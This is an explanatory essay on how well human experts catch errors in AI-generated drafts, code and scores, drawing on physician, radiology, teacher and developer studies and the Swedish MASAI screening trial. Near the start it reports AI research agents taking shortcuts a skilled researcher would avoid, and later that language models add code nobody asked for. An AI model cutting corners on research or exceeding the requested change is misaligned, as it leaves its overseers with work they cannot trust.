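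Even people who study AI can misjudge how it fails. Before their experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation and policy. Ten of twelve correctly expected the AI agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. But nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve, and seven of eleven expected them to report results selectively. The agents solved nearly every technical problem, and the researchers found no evidence in the logs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to improve their papers. A reviewer who expected unresolved errors and selective reporting might have spent most of their time checking whether the code ran and the results were reported honestly, and too little on whether the experiments were worth running.

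Reviewers also need the habit of looking for omissions. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, gives the examples of a missing test and a missing handler, the code that responds to an event such as an error. In journalism, an AI-drafted story about a hospital's debts could be accurate in every sentence and still lack the hospital's reply. Before approving a draft, the reviewer can ask what a competent colleague would have included, as Africa evidently did when he noticed the missing comparison.

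### Knowing the limits of one's own competence

Professionals are rarely expert in everything their job covers. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it the rule. Auditors who are good at judging hard data, such as the money customers owe, may be much worse at judging signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. An AI-drafted audit report might cover both unpaid invoices and possible fraud in the same confident tone, so reviewers have to notice where their competence ends. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise an unfamiliar situation as a mark of real expertise.

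Spinellis argues that developers who make a substantial change to unfamiliar code without AI have to understand the code first, or the change is unlikely to work. He calls this a "control gate". When an AI system has written the change and it has passed the automated tests, reviewers can approve it without finding out whether they understand it. They have to judge their own understanding, and Spinellis cites the "illusion of explanatory depth", the finding that people think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. Researchers first tested this by asking students about devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers.

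Writing code themselves was an imperfect test of developers' understanding, since they have always been able to write code that works for reasons they misunderstand. But they at least learned something when a change failed. Reviewers can recreate some of that test by explaining a change to a colleague before they approve it, which is close to what Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits would require of AI companies.

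### When can a reviewer trust a first impression?

Reviewers with many drafts to read often rely on a quick sense that something is right or wrong. Kahneman, who spent much of his career showing how such intuitions fail, and Klein, who studied fire commanders whose intuitions usually worked, found that they agreed on most points. Both regard skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern stored in memory. It can develop only if the environment contains reliable cues and the person has had enough opportunity to learn them. A burning building probably shows signs before it collapses, so a commander can learn to read them with experience. A trader has much less chance of learning to predict a share price, because the price already reflects any useful public information.

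Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the learner needs immediate and accurate feedback. Confidence does not show that these conditions were met. According to Kahneman and Klein, it often depends on how well the information fits together rather than how good it is, so a fluent machine draft may make reviewers more confident than they should be.

Machine output contains useful cues, such as a citation that cannot be traced or a total that does not add up, but these cues can change from one model to another. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The new agent used all of its money in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, whereas the Opus agents had left more than half of theirs unspent. It also found a dataset with real changes, while the Opus agents had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. But its experiments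 were again too small, and it again produced nothing new. A reviewer who had learned from the Opus agents would have expected the main weaknesses but misjudged some details, such as how much money the new agent would spend.

Feedback is the bigger problem. Return to the invented example of letters to patients, where one draft in ten was faulty, and suppose the reviewer reads 50 drafts a month and the model changes every four months. At the same error rates as before, she accepts 168 of the 200 drafts from each version, including 6 faulty ones. If she learns of only two of those 6 before the next version arrives, 1.2% of the drafts she accepted will appear to have been faulty, when the true figure is 3.6%. She will probably never hear about the 18 sound drafts she rejected, because nobody used them.

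People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environments" for situations like that of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he infected them, which made his hunches look correct. A reviewer can make a milder version of this mistake by rejecting a sound draft, rewriting it, and taking the success of the new version as proof that the old one was bad.

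Some kinds of review come closer to meeting the conditions than others. A developer can learn within minutes that a change fails a test, but may not learn for years that it made the program hard to maintain. When feedback comes this late or not at all, a feeling that something is wrong is still a good reason to read more closely, because a mistaken suspicion wastes only a little time. A feeling that everything is fine is a much weaker reason to approve the work.

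### Can people judge what they could not make?

Some answers, like the factors of a large number, are much easier to recognise than to find. Kahneman and Klein mention a puzzle that asks for a word that goes with *dive*, *light* and *rocket*. Few people find the answer quickly, but everyone can see that *sky* is right. Researchers disagree about how much professional work resembles this puzzle.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish the ability to do specialised work from the ability to talk about it competently, which they call interactional expertise. People acquire it by spending a long time among practitioners, as Collins did with gravitational-wave physicists. When other physicists compared his written answers to technical questions with a specialist's, they could not reliably tell which were his. This is good evidence that people can understand a field without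 practising it, but weaker evidence that they can review new work, since finding a fault in an unfamiliar result is a different task from answering questions well. Collins also took many years to acquire this expertise, so it is not a quick substitute for practice.

Rousse and Scapini argue that experts increasingly have to validate work they could not carry out themselves. In their case study, Maya had fifteen years' experience in restaurant accounting and none in programming when her employer gave her three months to build a dashboard. She could not judge ChatGPT's code by reading it, so she compared its results with her own Excel reports and the accounting system. This exposed a wrong total, but it would not have exposed a security flaw or a mistake that appears only with a kind of transaction the restaurants had not yet had. Rousse and Scapini drew the case from a consulting engagement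 that one of them led, and they don't report any independent check of the dashboard.

Spinellis takes nearly the opposite view, that developers need to understand a system better when they work with AI than without it. Besides the missing control gate, he points to the kind of faults AI produces. People make mistakes for many reasons, and a reviewer who thinks differently from the author has a fair chance of noticing them. A language model generates probable code, so its faults tend to look plausible. Spinellis bases this on older psychological research and on how language models work, and he offers no new measurements of reviewers.

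These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Maya was checking figures and Spinellis is writing about people who approve code. Someone who could not have produced the work can still judge it if they have a trustworthy result to compare it with. Nguyen and Africa had no such result, so they had to judge the method. Nguyen knew from experience that the agent's signals fail, but he could have learned just from reading that the proposed alarm duplicated earlier work, and so could someone with Collins's kind of expertise.

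Rowe goes further than Rousse and Scapini, suggesting that people no longer need to spend a decade mastering a craft before they can contribute something meaningful. He says they need taste instead, which they develop by studying good and bad examples and working out why some succeed. Taste might be enough to choose a poster, but Maya could not have used it to determine what the restaurants' revenue should be. Rousse and Scapini think a novice accountant can start using AI without first doing every reconciliation by hand, but needs enough first-hand training to sense when a figure is wrong.

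## How often do experts miss errors in machine output, and why?

Reviewers who know their subject still miss many errors. In two recent experiments, researchers planted errors in machine output and counted how many the reviewers caught. Physicians corrected about a third of the faulty drafts they saw, and people with teaching experience objected to 44% of the faulty scores. Researchers have to plant errors because they can't tell how many there are in ordinary work, where a clinic, for example, can list only the errors its physicians corrected.

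### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues used almost the same task as the portal message about dizziness and ibuprofen. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and edited them before "sending" them. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four.

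Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four drafts. One had a typo in a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

Between 35% and 45% of the 20 physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged, and others edited a draft but left the error in. Only five caught the child's condition. At most nine sent that draft unchanged, so at least six must have edited it and kept the wrong diagnosis. An edit is therefore weak evidence that the physician checked the draft.

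All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the simulation cannot show how many would have made the same mistakes writing their own replies. It also differed from a working clinic, where physicians can ignore a draft they dislike. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises a live trial in which only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. Serious errors may also be less common in practice than in the simulation. In another study in the same review, physicians judged that about 7% of GPT-4's replies to invented messages from cancer patients risked severe harm or death.

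The physicians in the simulation may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were in a study, or less careful because they knew no patient would read the replies.

### Wrong advice on a diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

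Physicians who received only sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the group with faulty advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the other group.

These figures average all six cases, but only three came with faulty advice. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it got only about 62% of the cases with faulty advice right. Only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was probably even larger.

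The comparison group had error-free advice, so the trial does not show whether faulty advice is worse than no advice. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a later trial that used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. All 72 physicians could consult recommendations that were wrong in three of six cases, and half also saw a warning cue about how reliable each recommendation was. The cue raised their reasoning scores by 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so physicians without it were evidently missing errors that others could avoid with help. But the cue came from three other AI models, so some physicians may have followed the warning without finding the error themselves.

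In both trials, half of the recommendations in the faulty set were wrong. Physicians would not expect a current model to be wrong that often, and a level of trust that might serve them well in ordinary use counted against them in the trials.

### Teachers who disagreed with the machine

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured both how often experts caught an AI's errors and how often they flagged errors that weren't there. EduPanel is an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people from universities in Taiwan, all with a degree and some teaching experience, first scored 12 videos on ten qualities without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw each AI score with the reasons for it, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong, but not that some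 of its scores had been deliberately altered.

The analysis covers 26 planted errors among 120 scores, again about 22%. Dong and colleagues counted an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 as a catch. By that measure, the experts caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the planted scores that were two points away from the AI's original score, 41% of those three points away and 55% of those four points away, where the best score on the five-point scale had been swapped for the worst or the reverse.

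Some of these misses may be differences of opinion. The experts agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the AI's scores, and a neutral rating of 3 counted as a miss. But Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that viewers could not verify from the video, which probably made the test easier.

The experts revised their own scores in only 21% of cases where the AI's score contained a planted error and 17% of cases where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without changing their ratings. But an expert who rejected a bad AI score and kept their own sound score did the right thing. The same reluctance would matter more in a workplace where the AI's score stands unless somebody changes it.

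The experts also missed errors that AI had not introduced. In a video about meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm, the narrator placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. EduPanel caught the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Experts miss some errors because they don't know the subject well enough.

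### Missing sentences in consultation notes

Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 general practitioners in the United Kingdom, of whom 141 used a scribe. Of these users, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About 41% said they corrected nearly all of it, while 16% corrected a tenth or less. The doctors considered most errors minor, but 14% rated them significant to critical.

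Doctors can report only the errors they notice. The 16% who make few corrections may have simpler consultations or a better scribe, or they may read their notes less closely. Even projects meant to find errors may check only a small share of the notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them.

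Researchers who compare notes with transcripts get closer to a true count of errors. *For the record* reports that 1.47% of note sentences contained hallucinations, which are statements with no basis in the consultation, and that 3.45% of transcript sentences contained information omitted from the notes. About 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

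The two rates have different denominators, so comparing them directly understates how much more common omissions can be. Suppose a consultation runs to 200 sentences and the note to 40. At these rates, the note would contain an average of 0.6 hallucinated sentences, 0.26 of them serious, and omit an average of 6.9 relevant sentences, 1.15 of them serious. The lengths are invented, but serious omissions would outnumber serious hallucinations whenever the transcript was much longer than the note.

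The doctor in this example can look for hallucinations by reading the 40 sentences and checking whether each is true. To look for omissions, the doctor has to go through the 200 sentences of the conversation, in the transcript or from memory. Some products automatically delete the recording and transcript, which protects the patient's privacy but means the doctor has to rely on memory.

It is harder to show that reviewers miss omissions more often than other errors. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, including the misspelt medicine. Clinicians also make omissions, and *For the record* reports that they omitted more than AI did in a direct comparison, though AI added more irrelevant and unfounded material.

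Human checking can also work well. According to the same review, it reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition is meant to transcribe speech word for word, so its mistakes often look odd. Mistakes in a summary written by a language model may not stand out in this way.

### Following the machine instead of looking

Researchers usually attribute such misses to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. The best-known medical experiment on this bias predates the trials with language models. Dratsch and colleagues, whose study Sánchez reviews, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared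 them. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%, so experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because its AI was imaginary and made far more mistakes than the systems radiologists use, and the ratings affected no patients.

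An eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews comes closer to measuring how the radiologists search. Ten readers from the United Kingdom's National Health Service examined 60 sets of breast images with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the typical reader found 71% when working alone and only 39% with the AI. The readers' eye movements changed only when the prompts were incorrect. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the study has the unaided comparison that the 2025 trial lacked. Its result resembles the problem of omissions, since the readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark to mean there was nothing to find.

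Automation bias may not depend on the advice coming from a machine. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. People may just be reluctant to reject advice when they are unsure.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. It also cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. Deferring is sometimes reasonable if a proper check would take as long as the task itself, and a physician who defers will be right as often as the machine is.

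Accuracy can fall even when people keep looking for evidence. A physician in the 2025 trial could have consulted other sources and still found the faulty recommendation's argument convincing. That physician would need better knowledge of the disease, while one who never consulted other sources would need a reason to do so.

### Starting from the draft

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a given starting point. It overlaps with automation bias, but it would occur even if the reviewer knew that a student had written the draft. The physicians who edited the reply about the child's stomach bug may have been anchored, because someone who improves the advice on fluids and rest has already accepted the diagnosis.

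Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. The researchers call this a form of automation bias, although anchoring would predict the same result.

Unlike the physicians, EduPanel's experts scored every video before they saw the AI's scores. They then revised about 66 of their 312 ratings on planted errors, but moved only about 11, under 4% of the total, toward the planted score. The physicians left two-thirds of the faulty drafts uncorrected, but the tasks were too different for the comparison to test anchoring. Adopting an error in EduPanel also took an extra step, because the experts had to change a score they had already given.

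### Fluent writing

A well-written draft may seem more accurate than it is. Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether fluency makes automation bias worse, though many people who write about language models treat the idea as obvious. Such a test would put the same error into a polished draft and a clumsy one, then compare how often reviewers caught it.

The indirect evidence comes mostly from ratings. *For the record* reports that AI-written notes scored higher for organisation and readability than for accuracy, and that good scores on quality scales did not reliably indicate clinical safety. After Biro's simulation, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use, although all but one had just sent at least one faulty reply. Their confidence could have come from the drafts' fluency or from having seen 14 drafts that were sound.

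Fluent text could hide an error. One speech recognition program, transcribing an orthodontist's instructions, changed at least 16 hours a day in a facemask to at least ten minutes. Both versions read equally well, so only someone who knew the treatment or remembered the instruction would notice the difference. Fluency is a poor explanation for why physicians missed the misspelt medicine in Biro's simulation, though, because a typo makes a sentence less polished. Those physicians probably read past the word.

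### When faults become rare

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' vigilance fell because most of the drafts were sound. Psychologists have found a similar effect in visual search, where people miss a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, more often when it seldom appears. This explanation is still a conjecture for machine drafts, because none of the experiments above gave reviewers the same faulty drafts at different error rates, and a 22% share of faulty drafts is hardly rare.

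The rarity of errors could matter because it makes a reviewer's flags less likely to be right. Suppose she checks 1,000 outputs, catches 70% of the faulty ones and flags 10% of the sound ones. If 10% of the outputs are faulty, she catches 70, misses 30 and raises 90 false alarms, so 44% of her flags are right. If a better machine reduces the error rate to 1% and her own two rates stay the same, she catches 7, misses 3 and raises 99 false alarms, so only about 7% of her flags are right.

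Each flag takes time because the reviewer has to check the draft against the patient's record. For every fault she finds, she checks about 14 drafts that turn out to be correct. She learns about these false alarms immediately but may never hear about a fault she missed, so she learns to flag less.

If she is no better than before at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, flagging less means catching less. In the standard model from signal detection, sensitivity is

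d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Her original rates give 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.81. If she demands enough evidence to reduce false alarms to 2% and her sensitivity stays at 1.81, her catch rate falls to about 40%.

| Faulty outputs | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Catches | Misses | False alarms | Flags that are right |
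|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 10% | 70 | 30 | 90 | 44% |
| 1% | 70% | 10% | 7 | 3 | 99 | 7% |
| 1% | 40% | 2% | 4 | 6 | 20 | 17% |
| 5% | 40% | 2% | 20 | 30 | 19 | 51% |

With the better machine and the stricter reviewer, the chance of missing each fault rises from 30% to 60%. Total misses still fall from 30 to 6 because the machine makes far fewer faults. If the machine had only halved its error rate, to 5%, the same change in the reviewer would have cancelled the improvement and left 30 misses. At an error rate below 3%, even a reviewer who caught nothing would miss fewer than the original 30, though the remaining faults could be more serious.

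Flagging less can be a reasonable response to a lower error rate. In the same model, the best threshold depends on the error rate and on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is about 4.5 times as bad and a tenth of the outputs are faulty, the reviewer does best by catching 70% of the faults and wrongly flagging 10% of the sound outputs. When only 1% are faulty, she does best by catching about two of the ten faults in 1,000 outputs and raising four or five false alarms. Keeping her original threshold would make sense only if a miss were about 50 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss could easily be that bad for a patient, but the reviewer is the one who has to deal with the false alarms.

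In breast screening, software can make readers more likely to miss the cancers it fails to mark and still reduce the number they miss overall. Suppose a reader working alone finds 71 of 100 cancers. With software that marks 80 of them, the reader confirms 95% of the marked cancers and finds 39% of the other 20, as in the eye-tracking study. The total rises to about 84, even though the reader is now much more likely to miss an unmarked cancer.

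The MASAI trial in Sweden, which Sánchez also reviews, found an overall benefit from AI support in practice. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and AI support cut the reading workload by 44%. Between screening rounds, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

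## How do reviewers ration their attention?

A reviewer who doesn't have time to read every draft closely can skim them all, or read some closely and let the others through. Most of the evidence on how experts choose comes from software developers describing their own habits. Firmer evidence comes from a randomised trial in Swedish breast screening, which tested a rule for deciding how many radiologists looked at each set of images.

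### How developers say they cope

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied developers at a large multinational software company in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The company is evidently Microsoft, where three of the four authors work and the fourth was an intern. They interviewed 24 developers, most chosen because they comment on an unusually large number of pull requests, then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. The typical respondent spends 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Different respondents saw different questions, so many figures are based on a few hundred people. Only 9% of invited developers took part, and those who find review a burden may have been more likely to respond.

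Of the 322 respondents who compared their reviewing with the time before AI tools, 71% agreed that it has shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. In addition, 56% said they spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem. Some interviewees welcomed the shift because they trusted AI reviewers to deal with small defects first. But reviewers may also be focusing on design because they are seeing it for the first time. In the survey, 44% said that authors discuss a design with them in advance less than they used to. (The paper's text gives 56%, apparently copied from the previous question.) An author with an AI agent can quickly build a design to see whether it works, so the reviewer may first hear of it when the code already exists.

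Other answers suggest that many developers have moved to design because they can't keep up with the code. Overly large changes have become more common for 60% of respondents and less common for 13%. Keeping up with the volume has become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. Almost half (47%) say they now more often review less thoroughly than they wanted to. Review leaves 56% more mentally drained than before, and 53% have less patience and focus for it. One interviewee said that "a switch flipped" and they no longer had the patience to read line by line.

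The survey can't distinguish developers who look at design because the small faults are gone from those who do so because they have no time to check anything else. The work reviewed by the second group may still contain small faults.

Newman and colleagues asked 616 developers which of eight strategies they use to manage their attention, and which they find most helpful. They then used a statistical model to estimate the chance that each strategy would rank first.

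| Strategy | Used by | Chance of ranking first (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to pay attention to within a change | 57% | 16% (12–20%) |
| Setting aside more time for review | 34% | 16% (11–21%) |
| Reviewing a smaller part of the code | 30% | 15% (10–20%) |
| Judging risk to decide how much attention a change needs | 36% | 13% (9–18%) |
| Ordering the queue by importance or by where one can add most | 40% | 11% (8–14%) |
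| Deciding up front whether to read in depth, wait for the author or skip | 41% | 10% (7–13%) |
| Not commenting on minor issues | 38% | 10% (7–13%) |
| Doing related reviews together | 21% | 9% (5–13%) |

The order is weak evidence of which strategy is best, because every interval includes 12.5%, the chance each of the eight would have of ranking first if all were equally helpful. The column on use is more informative. More than half of these developers choose what to read within a change, so their approval may cover only part of it.

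Survey respondents could also name two changes to the way teams work as the most helpful. Of these respondents, 27% named an expectation that authors review their own work before submitting it, by hand or with an AI tool, and 26% named giving reviewers more context on what the author intended. Better documentation of unwritten knowledge about the code came next, at 19%, and meetings about review culture came last, at 3%.

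These shares depend partly on how many people had come across each practice. About 41% had used or seen pre-review, 36% statements of intent, and only 12% training sessions. If respondents chose only among practices they knew, as the study's method suggests, about 83% of those who knew training sessions chose them, compared with about 72% for statements of intent and 66% for pre-review. But people who knew only one or two practices had little to choose from, so this ranking is no more reliable than the original one.

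All these figures are based on what developers said they found helpful. Nobody measured whether the practices saved time or caught more faults, and Newman and colleagues say that reported helpfulness does not demonstrate effectiveness. Pre-review also moves work to the author, who may not do it. One engineering manager asks his team to run a review agent before they open a pull request, then asks an AI the same question himself to check whether they did.

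A statement of intent gives the reviewer a standard to check the change against. Language models often add code that nobody asked for, and one interviewee, a manager, regularly asks authors whether they meant to include it. They often say no. He also has his team write a plan that explains the design and the reasons for it, and keep the plan with the change. A model can write such a plan too, but several interviewees complained that machine-written descriptions leave out why the author made the change. Survey respondents were less critical. Only 20% said that descriptions lack needed context more often than before, and 47% said less often.

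### What earns a close reading

Reviewers can't know which drafts are faulty before they read them, so they rely on cues. The most useful cue is probably how serious the consequences of an error would be. One of the developers interviewed gives priority to changes from a colleague who works on critical parts of the product. For the same reason, a newspaper editor with AI drafts of a recipe and a court report would read the court report first, even if the recipe were more likely to contain a mistake.

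A long change has more room for faults, and reviewers need more context before they can judge any of it. According to 18% of respondents, some teams block changes above a certain size or complexity. This can make each change easier to read, but splitting one change into five adds four items to the review queue.

Novelty matters because the reviewer, the machine or both may lack the relevant knowledge. Interviewees asked AI to help them understand a change more often when the change touched code they did not know. They also found AI-written changes less reliable in old codebases, where a model may copy a pattern that the team has been trying to remove.

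Knowing how a change was made can help a reviewer decide which faults to look for. One developer checks every condition in code that a person wrote, because people get the logic wrong. Another asks whether a change is needed at all if AI wrote the whole thing. Only 18% of respondents had used or seen a practice of telling reviewers how a change was made and how well its author understands it. Some interviewees doubted that this would help, because most changes mix human and AI work and a label such as "AI-authored" can mean almost anything.

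Members of the public use some of the same cues. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) asked 1,503 US adults in May 2025 an open question about whether, why and how they check AI output. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. About a quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources, most commonly through a search engine. Many check when the topic is important, the output is for work or a mistake would embarrass them. Those who don't check tend to use AI for entertainment, trust it, or feel that checking defeats the purpose. Some checked at first but stopped once they came to trust it.

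These answers are self-reported, and someone who runs one search a month could still say they check. The 11% who said they check when something looks suspicious rely on the weakest cue. Kelley and colleagues point out that this habit fails when the output contains only errors that are hard to spot.

### When a good name says less

Reviewers have long adjusted how closely they read based on the author's record, skimming a careful colleague's work and going through a newcomer's line by line. One developer in the Microsoft study said this no longer works, and that every change now needs the same scrutiny "as if an intern has written the code."

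An author's good reputation used to indicate both that they were competent and that they had thought about the work. With AI, even an excellent engineer can now submit a change without having read it. In the survey, 49% of respondents said that authors are unable to explain or justify a change more often than before, while 26% said this happens less often.

Editors have the same problem with expert contributors. Andrew, in *Generative AI has broken the subject matter expert/editor relationship*, writes about managing technical documentation for Google's Chrome browser. Drafts from known experts used to need heavy rewriting, but her team could generally assume the technical content was right. Now the drafts look polished but contain inaccuracies. An expert may have asked an AI tool to improve the prose and missed that it also changed some code, or may be covering a wider range of subjects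 and relying on AI for research. Her writers now have to check whether a programming interface has the functions described and whether the people quoted said those things. This is one editor's account, with no count of errors, but it explains how a conscientious expert can submit faulty work.

A made-up example shows how much less a reviewer can infer from an author's name when she sends some drafts unread. Suppose 2% of a careful colleague's drafts are faulty when she has read them, compared with 20% of a newcomer's. The reviewer has good reason to spend far less time on hers. Now suppose she sends half her drafts unread, and those are as bad as the newcomer's. Her overall error rate rises to 11%, so her drafts go from being a tenth as likely to be faulty as the newcomer's to just over half as likely. If she truthfully marks the drafts she has read, the reviewer can again treat those as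 having a 2% risk. This is a good reason to ask authors what they have read and understood, which may matter more than which tool they used.

### An hour for twelve drafts

Cues are useful only if the reviewer acts on them. Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes for twelve drafts. Two are risky, and each would cause an expected loss of 20 units if nobody read it. The other ten would cause an expected loss of 1 each. The total at stake is 50. Reading a draft for t minutes catches a share

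1 − e^(−t/10)

of its expected loss, so the first minutes catch the most and later ones catch less and less. Five minutes catch 39%, ten minutes 63% and thirty minutes 95%.

If the reviewer gives every draft five minutes, the remaining loss is 50 × e^(−0.5), or 30.3. If she spends half an hour on each risky draft and ignores the rest, the remaining loss is 40 × e^(−3) + 10, or 12.0. Even if she had only half an hour in total, splitting it between the two risky drafts would leave a loss of 18.9, much less than the 30.3 left after an hour divided equally among all the drafts.

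Reviewers divide their time best when an extra minute would reduce expected loss by the same amount on every draft that gets any time. After 30 minutes of review, a risky draft has an expected loss of about 1, the same as an unopened low-risk draft. Reviewers should therefore split a second hour among all twelve drafts, about five minutes each, which would reduce the total remaining loss from 12.0 to 7.3.

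Real reading doesn't follow such a smooth curve, because a developer who opens an unfamiliar change may need several minutes to work out what it does before finding any problems. If each draft takes four minutes to understand, dividing the time equally leaves only one useful minute per draft and a remaining loss of 45.2. Concentrating on the two risky drafts leaves a loss of 13.0, so this start-up time strengthens the case for reading fewer drafts properly. It also explains why some developers group related reviews, so they can use the same background knowledge for several changes.

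All this depends on the risk labels being informative. If they were worthless, so that the two risky drafts could be any of the twelve, reading only the two labelled as risky would leave an expected loss of 42.1. The reviewer would do better to go back to spending five minutes on each draft.

### Reading a low-risk draft at random

The reviewer who never opens a low-risk draft cannot find out that its label is wrong until the draft has done some harm. She can fix this by taking five minutes from the risky drafts and spending them on one low-risk draft chosen at random, which raises the expected loss only from 12.0 to 12.2.

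Suppose the system labels one risky draft in every batch of ten as routine, say because it treats all letters about repeat prescriptions that way, and that this draft carries an expected loss of 20. If the reviewer reads only the two drafts labelled as risky, the remaining expected loss is 31.0 per batch. If she discovers the mistake and divides her hour among all three risky drafts, it falls to 17.1.

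She may take many batches to discover the problem, because her random choice falls on the mislabelled draft only one time in ten. If that draft always contains a fault, and five minutes of checking give a 39% chance of noticing it, each batch has about a 4% chance of exposing the problem. The chance rises to 55% after 20 batches and 87% after 50. Fifty random checks add about 9 units of expected loss, but correcting the label reduces expected loss by more than that in a single batch.

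The reviewer has to choose at random which drafts labelled low-risk to check. If she opens only those that look odd, she learns how often odd-looking drafts are faulty and nothing about the rest. Someone able to recognise the fault also has to read each chosen draft properly, because careless audits would make bad labels look reliable. She needs to record the result even when no fault is found, because she needs the number of sound drafts to judge how far to trust the label.

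Random checks take a long time to find rare mistakes, as the earlier calculation for comprehension audits shows. They are more useful for detecting that a whole category of work has the wrong label, or that a new version of the machine has made an old label out of date.

### One reader or two

Sweden's MASAI trial tested the use of AI risk scores to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram in routine breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although they find cancer in only about one in 200 women screened. In the trial's AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

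Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, reported on the first 80,000 women. The AI group divided as follows, leaving out 306 examinations that the software failed to score:

| Risk score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
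| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

About 7% of the examinations contained 85% of the cancers that the radiologists found. The trial did not time the reading, but Lång and colleagues assume about 50 examinations an hour. At that speed, a radiologist would find one cancer every half-hour when reading examinations scored 10, every four hours at scores 8 and 9, and every hundred hours at scores 1 to 7.

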